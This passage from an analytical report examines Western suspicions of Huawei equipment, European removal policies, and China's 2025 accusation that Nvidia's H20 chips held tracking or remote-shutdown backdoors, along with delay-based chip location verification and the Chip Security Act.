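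Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving it. The NCSC described this as only a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. A product that had already gone through the improvement programme turned out to have significant vulnerabilities.

### Careless or deniable

The NCSC blamed the defects on bad engineering and did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference". It wrote that a range of attackers could exploit them, but it knew of no case in Britain where anyone had. The defects fit this explanation fairly well. A Chinese agency that wanted private access to British networks would have little use for a flaw that American or Russian hackers could also find, and 70 copies of an encryption library would not help it spy.

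A US official was more suspicious of the same findings, arguing that such flaws could serve as deniable backdoors. A spy agency with influence over a careless manufacturer could ask it to leave a particular mistake in place or add another. If an inspector found the flaw, the company would apologise and fix it, as it had with hundreds of others. The command that switched off a product's protections fits either explanation. Someone at Huawei wrote it on purpose, and it would be very useful to an intruder. The NCSC thought it came from a poor repair process, which is plausible, but a company hiding something would say the same.

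Planted code has been disguised in this way before. In December 2015 the American company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Part of it was a secret password that worked on every device. The password was made to look like an ordinary line left over from debugging, so a reviewer skimming the code could easily have missed it. Juniper said it had not put the code there, so the case also shows that a planted flaw does not prove the maker's guilt.

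The British findings are good evidence that Huawei wrote bad software, but very weak evidence about whether it also planted flaws deliberately. A careless company would produce hundreds of mistakes whether or not it had agreed to plant a few more. Officials judging Huawei's intent therefore had to rely mostly on what they already thought of the company and the Chinese government.

The remedy still depends on whether the flaws are deliberate, since money and better training can fix bad engineering but won't help if the supplier wants the flaws. Even if the flaws are accidental, China might have an advantage over other attackers. Since September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. When a foreign inspector reports a flaw to Huawei for repair, the Chinese government may therefore learn of it too.

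It is also hard to say how much worse Huawei was than its competitors, because Ericsson and Nokia have never had an inspection centre like Huawei's at Banbury. In 2019 the American security company Finite State compared some of Huawei's network equipment with products from Juniper and Arista, and Huawei came out worse. Finite State reported that 55% of the Huawei software images it scanned had at least one "potential backdoor", a term it used for things like built-in passwords. Many of these could be ordinary vulnerabilities. Huawei objected to the method and complained that Finite State had not contacted it first.

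### Allegations of actual misuse

Even if inspection could not show what Huawei intended, proof that someone had used its equipment for spying might. Journalists and governments have made several allegations of such spying, which vary widely in quality.

Some reported cases show access without showing spying by China. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei equipment in Italy about ten years earlier. Vodafone confirmed the vulnerabilities, but said that the main one was a diagnostic function that Huawei had failed to remove after development, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access. Bloomberg's documents suggested that Huawei had claimed to have removed the function when it was still there, which looks worse than failing to remove it. In 2021 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant described a confidential 2010 report in which consultants told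 the operator KPN that Huawei staff could have listened to any of its mobile customers. The consultants did not establish that anyone had done so.

Other cases involve reported spying, but do not clearly show Huawei spying for China. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had built, had sent their data to Shanghai every night for five years. Huawei had supplied equipment for the building, but the reporting did not show that Huawei's equipment or staff had sent the data, and both China and the African Union denied the story. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is true, it reflects badly on the company, but the technicians were working for its customers rather than for the Chinese government.

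In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces that equipment makers build for police wiretaps, and that the United States had known about this since 2009. Only the operator and the authorities are supposed to control these interfaces, so undisclosed access for the manufacturer would be a backdoor. The officials showed their evidence to allies but not to the public, and they did not describe any occasion on which Huawei had used the access. Huawei denied having it.

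The most serious claim, if accurate, comes from a Bloomberg report of December 2021. Former officials said that in 2012 Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update installed on an Australian operator's network. They said the code recorded traffic, sent it to China and then deleted itself, and they believed that Chinese intelligence had agents among the Huawei technicians who maintained the equipment. This is what the critics had feared, and the number of former officials who had heard about it makes invention unlikely, so the account deserves more weight than a rumour. But Huawei and the Australian operators that Bloomberg approached rejected it or said they knew nothing of it, and nobody has published the code or named the operator, so others cannot check the account as they could a technical report.

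Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which the New York Times and Der Spiegel described in 2014, showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers in Shenzhen. The agency wanted to find out whether the company had links to the Chinese army and to learn how to exploit Huawei equipment in other countries. The published documents did not reveal links to the army, but they show that a foreign agency could plan to spy through Huawei's products without Huawei's help.

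Britain's House of Commons Defence Committee went further than most in October 2020, when it said there was "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party apparatus. It relied largely on witnesses, including an investor who said the Chinese state had subsidised the company's growth and a researcher who described employees' links to intelligence work. Subsidies and personal links bear on whether Huawei would refuse an order from Beijing, but they aren't evidence that it had tampered with equipment. Huawei replied that the report was "built on opinion rather than fact". That was fair about tampering but too dismissive of the evidence on the company's ties to the state.

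### Living with the risk or removing it

The British officials who wanted to manage the risk designed networks on the assumption that any supplier's equipment might fail or come under attack. They never claimed that Huawei was trustworthy. Operators would keep Huawei out of the core, restrict who could send commands to its base stations and use other suppliers alongside it. The need for several suppliers was also an argument against a ban, because excluding Huawei would leave most operators with only Ericsson and Nokia, and a flaw in either could then affect a large part of the country. The NCSC regarded its long list of discovered defects as a sign that the system worked.

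Australian officials tested this approach and rejected it. Simeon Gilding, who had worked on the question at the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote in 2020 that his team drew up pages of protective measures and concluded that none would stop a capable state working through a supplier. The team had imagined being Chinese intelligence officers with the power to direct a maker of 5G equipment. They decided they could do a great deal of damage without anyone noticing, and could plausibly deny it if someone did.

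The Australians also argued that keeping Huawei out of the core would protect less in 5G than in earlier networks, because some sensitive functions move out of the core and closer to the base stations. British officials thought operators could still keep the core separate from the base stations. They disagreed partly about how operators would build their networks, and reasonable engineers took both sides.

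The better argument for exclusion is that Britain could lose Huawei's cooperation in a crisis. Managing the risk requires the supplier to keep sending repairs, answering questions and handing over source code. Huawei did all of this in peacetime, if slowly. In a war or a severe crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could order it to stop. Britain would then lose its protection when it most needed it, and operators could not replace thousands of base stations in a week.

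Huawei answered that no government had published proof of wrongdoing in its three decades of business. It also said that its employees owned the company and that Beijing had never asked it to install a backdoor. Ren said that he would rather close the company than spy for anyone, and in 2019 its chairman offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, including Britain's. Such a promise would offer some protection against spying for commercial gain, but little if the Chinese state secretly ordered the company to spy.

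Excluding Huawei doesn't keep Chinese hackers out, either. In 2024 American officials revealed that a group they call Salt Typhoon, which they link to the Chinese government, had broken into several of the largest American telephone companies. These companies had long avoided Huawei, so the hackers got in through equipment from other makers, including the American company Cisco. Banning Huawei removes one route, perhaps the most convenient one, but leaves neglected vulnerabilities in other suppliers' products.

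### How the bans came about

The House Intelligence Committee issued the first major American warning in October 2012. It advised companies to buy from other suppliers, mainly because Huawei had not given it satisfactory answers about its ownership, its finances and its relationship with the Chinese state. The published report did not prove any spying, although a classified annex may have contained more. Later that month Reuters reported that a separate review for the White House had found no clear evidence that Huawei had spied for China, but had found vulnerabilities that hackers could use. This evidence was ambiguous in the same way as the British findings, the worst of which came six years later.

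In August 2018, the Australian government told operators that suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" could put 5G networks at risk. The statement named neither Huawei nor China, but Huawei understood that it was excluded.

The same month, Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it. Huawei sued on much the same grounds as Kaspersky had, and lost in February 2020. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist, the Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. The department mainly cited American charges that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran, which Huawei denied. It did not cite flaws in Huawei's equipment.

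In January 2020 Britain chose to manage the risk by banning Huawei from the core of 5G networks and from sensitive places such as nuclear sites, and limiting its share of the rest to 35%. Less than six months later, it reversed the decision, ordering operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American policy had changed in the meantime, but British inspectors had found no Chinese plot.

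Huawei designed many of its own chips, but foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC made them using American tools and software. In May 2020 Washington required those manufacturers to get a licence, which threatened to cut off the supply. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and the knowledge the Banbury inspectors had built up over ten years would not cover the new designs. The HCSEC Oversight Board had already seen Huawei start replacing American components after the 2019 blacklisting. The centre expected to need more effort and skill to analyse the new hardware, which might limit how many products Britain could use.

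The earlier American sanctions had also made Huawei's equipment somewhat less safe in more direct ways. HCSEC belonged to Huawei, so it was on the blacklist too and had trouble obtaining some of the tools it used to look for flaws. Many of Huawei's products in Britain ran on an old operating system from another company, and the blacklisting probably made it harder for Huawei to get support for that system. By December 2019 operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards.

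Huawei said the British decision was "about US trade policy and not security". The Observer reported that British officials had privately told the company that geopolitics had played a part, and that they might revisit the ban if Donald Trump lost the presidency. Many Conservative members of Parliament had also opposed the January compromise. But the chip problem was real, and British officials would have had to deal with it whatever they thought of Trump. It is a good reason to stop buying new equipment but a weaker reason to remove 5G equipment that the inspectors already understood, so politics probably explains more of the order to remove it.

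### The removals in late 2026

The American removal programme mostly concerns small rural operators, which had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap. Congress created the programme in 2020 and gave it $1.9 billion, but the operators' approved costs came to almost $5 billion, so at first the Federal Communications Commission could cover only about 40% of each claim. Some operators said they could not afford to finish the work. In December 2024 Congress let the Commission borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it from the sale of radio frequencies.

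Germany chose a slower and narrower removal. Under a 2024 agreement with the government, its three main operators must remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace critical functions in the systems that manage the rest of the network. The agreement largely spared the base stations. *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (dasTECHNO, 2026) cites a November 2026 report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that the German network regulator now wanted to classify all base station functions as critical. This would let the Interior Ministry ban Chinese models, but the regulator has not made a final decision, and the operators call the plan disproportionate. Replacing base stations could be difficult because makers sell them as integrated systems whose parts may not work with a competitor's (Semlali,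 *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois dans ses réseaux*, 2026).

German politics had become more hostile to Chinese equipment over the summer, after a failure of the railway's radio system stopped trains across the country in June. WinFuture's *Nach Bahn-Chaos* (2026) attributes the failure to a maintenance error, but the failure still prompted calls to quickly remove Chinese technology from critical infrastructure. The outage showed how much damage the loss of a communications network can do, but provided no evidence that a Chinese supplier had caused such a loss or would.

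The European Commission tried to settle the question for the whole European Union with a proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, published on 20 January 2026. The revision would have let the Commission designate countries as cybersecurity risks and treat suppliers with ties to them as high-risk. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months from the publication of a supplier list to remove high-risk suppliers' components from the most important parts of their networks (Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine parmi les pays* (2026)). The draft covered 18 sectors, including energy and transport (Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026)).

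Operators fought the proposal, mostly over cost. The Austrian company Magenta cited an industry estimate that replacing Chinese equipment could cost European operators up to €40 billion, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026). The chief executives of 17 operators warned that removal could consume the money they need for 5G and 6G, as the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) reported, and Deutsche Telekom urged the German government to resist. Chinese state media had an obvious interest in publicising these complaints, but the operators really would have to pay. (The industry estimate also comes from a lobby with a reason to aim high.)

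Magenta wanted "objective certification" instead of exclusion by origin. China made a similar demand at the World Trade Organization in June and attacked the draft's use of "non-technical risks" as arbitrary, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). Certification would probably have caught the old copies of OpenSSL, but even the Banbury laboratory could not certify what Huawei would do under orders from Beijing.

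At the end of November the EU's member governments dropped the power to designate countries, reportedly because they feared Chinese retaliation. They kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment, and the effort to remove Huawei from critical systems continues, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026). The Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis criticised the retreat. The revision is not yet law, and national policies still differ widely. Germany and Spain are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, but in October Germany was preparing to expel Huawei while Spain decided to keep it in its mobile networks (El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026)).

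## Nvidia: China's suspicion of tracking and remote shutdown in AI chips

Western governments distrusted Huawei and Kaspersky because a rival state could give the companies orders. Chinese officials have the same worry about American suppliers, and they had documents to support it before most of the Western bans began. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked thousands of the agency's files. One, published in 2014, described how staff intercepted routers and servers bound for foreign customers, fitted them with spying implants and sent them on. A photograph showed staff opening a box with Cisco's name on it. Nothing suggests that Cisco knew, but the customer's equipment would have been compromised anyway.

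China reacted mostly through government purchasing. In May 2014 it banned Windows 8 from new government computers, a few weeks after Microsoft had stopped issuing updates for Windows XP, which many Chinese offices still used. In August it dropped Symantec and Kaspersky from a list of approved antivirus software, three years before American agencies had to remove Kaspersky. Cisco had 60 products on the central government's purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Most products added to the list in those years were Chinese, so the policy helped domestic companies whether or not it improved security.

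The next large case concerned Micron, an American memory chip maker. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) recounts that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened a security review of the company on 31 March 2023 and failed it on 21 May. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from Micron, and many other Chinese companies became wary of it. The CAC said it had found "relatively serious" security problems but described none of them. A plain memory chip cannot send data anywhere by itself, although the drives Micron also makes contain small processors with their own software. The review began less than six months after Washington sharply restricted chip exports to China, and Micron was easy to punish because Samsung, SK Hynix and several Chinese companies make similar products.

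Nvidia is much harder to replace. It designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most of the world's advanced AI models, and Chinese companies have wanted more of them than the United States would let them buy.

### The summons

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, limiting its performance to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale anyway in April 2025, then reversed the decision in mid-July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors that would let their makers switch on cameras or collect data. It advised people in the most sensitive posts to use domestic chips and operating systems. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

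Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) lists the regulator's three reasons for summoning Nvidia. Serious security problems had supposedly come to light in Nvidia's chips, some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator did not name the lawmakers or the experts, and it published no technical evidence, such as a test of an H20, suspicious code, or an example of a chip that had reported its position or switched itself off.

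One of the lawmakers was Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. That spring he told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted rules that would prevent a chip from starting up without a proper export licence. The regulator may well have had this report in mind, but its claim went further than the experts' did. They thought that Nvidia's chips could support tracking, which does not mean that anyone had turned it on or hidden it from buyers.

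Nvidia told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and did not let anyone access or control them remotely. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial. He argued that building a kill switch into a chip would help hackers, since anyone who learned how to trigger it could use it against hospitals and banks as easily as against smugglers. He also rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature, saying that a phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it.

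Outsiders can't verify this denial, just as they can't verify Kaspersky's or Huawei's. The H20 belongs to a generation of chips with about 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia keeps much of the design and firmware (the built-in software that starts and manages the chip) secret. Nvidia is also subject to American law, so the argument from jurisdiction applies to its sales to Chinese buyers. But that argument would have applied equally in 2024, when China let its companies buy large numbers of H20s.

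The summons had little legal force. It is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts Nvidia's largest likely fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal review like Micron's was the more serious threat, because it could have barred the H20 from government agencies and state-owned companies. The regulator does not appear to have opened such a review or published any finding from the summons.

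### Measuring distance by delay

American lawmakers wanted chips tracked because of smuggling. Companies in places like Malaysia legally import restricted chips, relabel them and ship them to China. The companies often then disappear. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China this way in three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export rules, has too few staff to track every shipment.

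GPS can't reliably locate the chips, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler can fake them. The leading alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. A message has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

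Suppose a cloud company in Singapore says a GPU it bought is in a local data centre, but an American inspector suspects that someone has taken it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A trusted server in Singapore, which researchers call a landmark, sends the GPU a message and times the reply. If the GPU is where the company says, the reply might take 2 milliseconds, which would place it within 200 kilometres of the server. That area includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but no part of China. A signal to Shanghai and back would travel 7,600 kilometres, which takes 38 milliseconds even along a perfectly straight cable, and real cables are longer because they follow the coast. Any reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore clear the company of the inspector's suspicion.

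A slow reply is harder to interpret. If it takes 45 milliseconds, the GPU could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, possibly in Shanghai, or it could be in Singapore on a congested network. The inspector would repeat the test many times and use only the fastest reply, since congestion delayed it least. If even the fastest reply is slow, the inspector has a reason to visit the data centre but no proof of smuggling.

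Errors can only go in one direction because everything that disturbs the message adds time. Routers hold it in a queue, cables take detours, and the chip needs a moment to compose its answer. A dishonest owner can add a further delay. All of this makes the chip seem farther away than it is. To make it seem nearer, a smuggler would have to send the signal faster than light can travel. (Light moves faster through air or empty space than through glass, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a radio or satellite link could beat the fibre. A cautious inspector would read 10 milliseconds as 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Shanghai.)

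A smuggler could instead try to cheat by leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in the GPU's place. To prevent this, the server puts a new random number in every message, and the GPU has to sign it with a secret key stored inside the chip. Only the holder of the secret key can calculate this digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The computer in Singapore does not have the secret key, so it must forward the number to Shanghai and wait for the signature to come back, which takes the same 38 milliseconds. It cannot replay an old signature because the number is different each time.

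The method still depends on the key staying in the chip. If someone extracted it and copied it onto the computer in Singapore, the GPU could be anywhere. The landmark also has to be in the right place and run by someone honest. These are weaknesses, but extracting keys from thousands of modern chips would be much harder than relabeling boxes.

The method is also not very precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a third of a millisecond. An inspector could tell whether a chip was in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which building it was in.

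The cost would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The 100 to 500 new landmark servers required would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Existing servers might work instead, since one successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers.

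### How tracking differs from remote shutdown

A GPU that takes part in this test only replies to a server's message. To be shut down remotely, it would also have to accept outside commands, or stop working unless it received permission to continue. Transformer points out that measuring delay requires no kill switch. A Chinese company could block the server's messages at the edge of its network, and its GPUs would keep training models. The Americans would notice that the replies had stopped and might refuse to sell the company more chips, but they couldn't shut down the ones it already had.

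An operating licence would disable a chip if its owner blocked the location messages. For example, a GPU might need a new signed permit every 30 days, which Nvidia would issue only if the chip had passed a location check. Without the permit, the chip would stop working. The licence would rely on some of the same parts as location verification, including the secret key and firmware that the owner can't easily alter, so a government that has put tracking in place has done part of the work needed for remote shutdown. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to mention the two together, though they wrote as if both already existed.

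Washington would have learned little from verifying the location of H20s. American rules allowed the chip in China, so finding one there would not expose a smuggler. The Americans might learn that some H20s had moved from a retailer's data centre to a city with a large military laboratory, which China would prefer to keep secret. But they would need landmark servers near both places, and Beijing could refuse to allow them.

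A tracking function required by American law would not be a backdoor, because it would not be hidden, but a Chinese buyer might dislike it just as much. The distinction matters for judging Nvidia, which denied having backdoors but would have to follow whatever law Congress passed.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill that worried Beijing, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties followed with their own version on 15 May. The bill would have required companies to build location verification into advanced AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Companies would have had 180 days after the bill became law to comply. In July, about a week before the H20 summons, the White House also told officials in its AI Action Plan to explore using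 location verification.

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a study of whether they could work. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Researchers had tried the method on Nvidia's chips by then, so "untested" was at least an exaggeration.

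Its opponents had a better argument, which was that a legal requirement to track chips might persuade some countries to buy from Huawei, when the Trump administration wanted them to build their AI on American technology. This could happen no matter how well the tracking worked. Nvidia could cite the H20 summons as an example, since China, one of its largest foreign markets, had turned against a product because of a bill that Congress had not passed.

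The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 was looser. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have up to a year to impose its choice. It could satisfy the law by sending people to count chips, without putting any tracking function in them. Rehman objects that audits on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice.

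In *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill say it "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause they quote only bars reading the law as requiring them. This would only partly reassure a Chinese buyer, because the clause doesn't prohibit kill switches.

In November 2026 Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, gave a different account, telling MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could implement the safeguards. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview, in which Foster recalled the representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

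Foster's account is believable, despite his interest in saying that the bill is practical, because it agrees with what independent experts said in 2025 and with what Nvidia has since done. The association may also have been sincere, since it speaks for many chipmakers and some of their products may lack the features that Nvidia's have. But a member of Congress who listened only to the public statements would have badly underestimated what Nvidia could do.

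Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under it, advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a licence check before they could connect. This is close to the plan he described in 2025, and to the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator complained about.

The Chip Security Act has moved closer to becoming law. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) reports that Congress took up chip controls with new energy after the disclosure of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports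 that this was the last approval the measures needed before the text came out. The Act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. One of the other bills would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

Neither chamber had voted on the final package by 4 December. At a Senate hearing that week, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

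China objected to the three bills in July 2026, when the Senate first planned to put them in the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, accused the United States of politicising trade and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. His published remarks concern Chinese companies' access to technology and don't mention tracking or spying. Little can be inferred from the omission, since only one of the three bills deals with tracking. But a year earlier, the tracking proposal had been the regulator's main reason for questioning the H20.

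### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Huang was due to answer questions from House committees the next day. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions the company has sold.

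The tool assesses a chip's location from the delay in its communications and from telemetry, the routine data that a server reports about itself, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It had apparently begun applying pressure earlier in Southeast Asia, where cloud companies reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

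Nvidia first presented the software in 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to keep their GPUs running well. The software could read data from a chip but not change how the chip worked. This fitted Reber's distinction between a hidden mechanism and a feature that the owner controls. That distinction is weaker now because a neocloud in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's chips will have to run the software, and the records exist so that American officials can audit them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

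Nvidia has still not done what the Chinese regulator accused it of. It announced the requirement publicly, and its statement does not describe a way to switch a GPU off. The requirement applies to companies that rent out chips outside China, not to the owners of H20s in Chinese data centres. It may affect Chinese AI developers indirectly, because many of them rent GPUs in Southeast Asia. If the Americans knew that a rented chip was in Malaysia, they still would not know what a Chinese customer was using it for, but the chip would be harder to move to China later. Chinese officials do not seem to have commented on the requirement in its first few days.

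### Fear or support for domestic chips

Beijing may have treated the H20 as it did because officials really feared that the United States would use the chip against them, or because they wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

China's fear had a reasonable basis. Its officials knew from Snowden's files that American agencies had tampered with exported hardware, and the American press had reported that a congressman wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. The timing is also consistent with this fear, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia shortly after the White House endorsed location verification. The pressure on buyers in August 2025 was reportedly strongest for government work, where a compromised chip would do the most harm.

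But the summons also came about two weeks after Washington let the H20 back into China, just when Chinese companies were about to order more. American officials had made those orders embarrassing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Other officials argued that selling it would slow Huawei's growth. Chinese officials could have concluded from these statements alone that the H20 was a bad purchase, even if they had never worried about backdoors.

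Events in September point the same way. The Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Officials had earlier asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with those Nvidia could legally sell, and had concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. If the report is right, officials based the decision on the performance of Chinese chips, which is irrelevant to whether an American chip contains a backdoor.

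China's later treatment of the H200 is a rough test of how seriously officials suspected a backdoor in the H20. The H200 is considerably more powerful, but both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and share much of their design, so a hardware backdoor in one would probably be in the other. If officials had found or strongly suspected one, they should have kept the H200 out as well, at least until Nvidia had answered their questions.

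Beijing has allowed some Nvidia chips into China. President Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there in December 2025, and in January 2026 Beijing cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy it, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner. Deliveries were slow, and in July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers. Each had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000 (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted temporary relief from a shortage of chips for training AI models and was still determined to become self-sufficient. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received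 about 10,000 chips by August.

The regulator had not publicly cleared Nvidia in the meantime, but Chinese companies needed the chips more than they had a year earlier, and Chinese alternatives were evidently not good enough for all the work. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that Nvidia's chips contained a working backdoor.

It does not rule out a milder fear. The Straits Times lists cybersecurity among Beijing's considerations in July 2026, alongside demand for AI and protection of the domestic industry. A government can sensibly accept a risk in a private company's training centre that it would not accept in a ministry or a power grid. Engineers can keep a training centre offline for much of its work, and if the chips stop, they can resume training later from a saved copy of the model. Britain's January 2020 compromise on Huawei rested on similar reasoning.

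The small quantities only partly show what officials wanted. They would do little against spying, since 10,000 compromised chips could leak nearly as much as 100,000. They make more sense if officials worried about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off, because a company with mostly Chinese chips can survive losing a few American ones. They make equal sense if officials wanted to save most of the market for Huawei. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of the H200s each company may buy under its American licence, perhaps 100,000 apiece, must stay outside the mainland. The United States can track or cut off chips more easily in Southeast Asia than in China, so if Beijing set that condition, it was probably more concerned about its chipmakers than about American spies.

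On balance, support for domestic chips explains the timing and size of China's restrictions better than fear of a backdoor does. Fear of dependence is harder to discount, because it leads to almost the same policy as protecting Huawei and has a stronger basis in events. In April 2025 Washington stopped H20 sales with an export rule. Faisal reports that Nvidia had also stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026. A Chinese company that had planned around either chip would have been hurt when sales stopped, even if the chips had no backdoor or kill switch.

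### Was the suspicion right?

China's suspicion was partly right, mostly about American intentions. The United States did want to know where its chips went, and Congress is now close to requiring a way to find out. Foster's account and the spread of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced only months after the summons, suggest that the claim that Nvidia's tracking technology was mature was also right.

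In August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of servers with advanced AI chips, to catch smugglers. Some of the trackers were in the packaging and a few were reportedly inside the servers. This is the closest thing to what the regulator had described, but nothing suggests that Nvidia had built trackers into its chips. The officials were also looking for goods being sent to China illegally, whereas the H20 could be sold there legally.

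The accusation about remote shutdown has less support. The Chip Security Act doesn't require that capability, and Foster's licensing plan has not become law. If it did, new chips would have something close to the control that the regulator alleged, but that would not show that the H20 had it in 2025.

Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20 either. Like every large chipmaker, Nvidia regularly reports and fixes vulnerabilities in its software, so the regulator could have found some if it had looked, but it did not point to any. A secret finding is possible, but it would make the approval of the H200 very odd.

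China's suspicion was therefore a fairly good forecast of American policy, but there was no support for it as a claim about the product. The regulator could have predicted the policy without examining any chips, because the lawmakers had published their bill and Foster had explained the plan to a news agency.

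## Whether rivalry makes states better at spotting compromised technology

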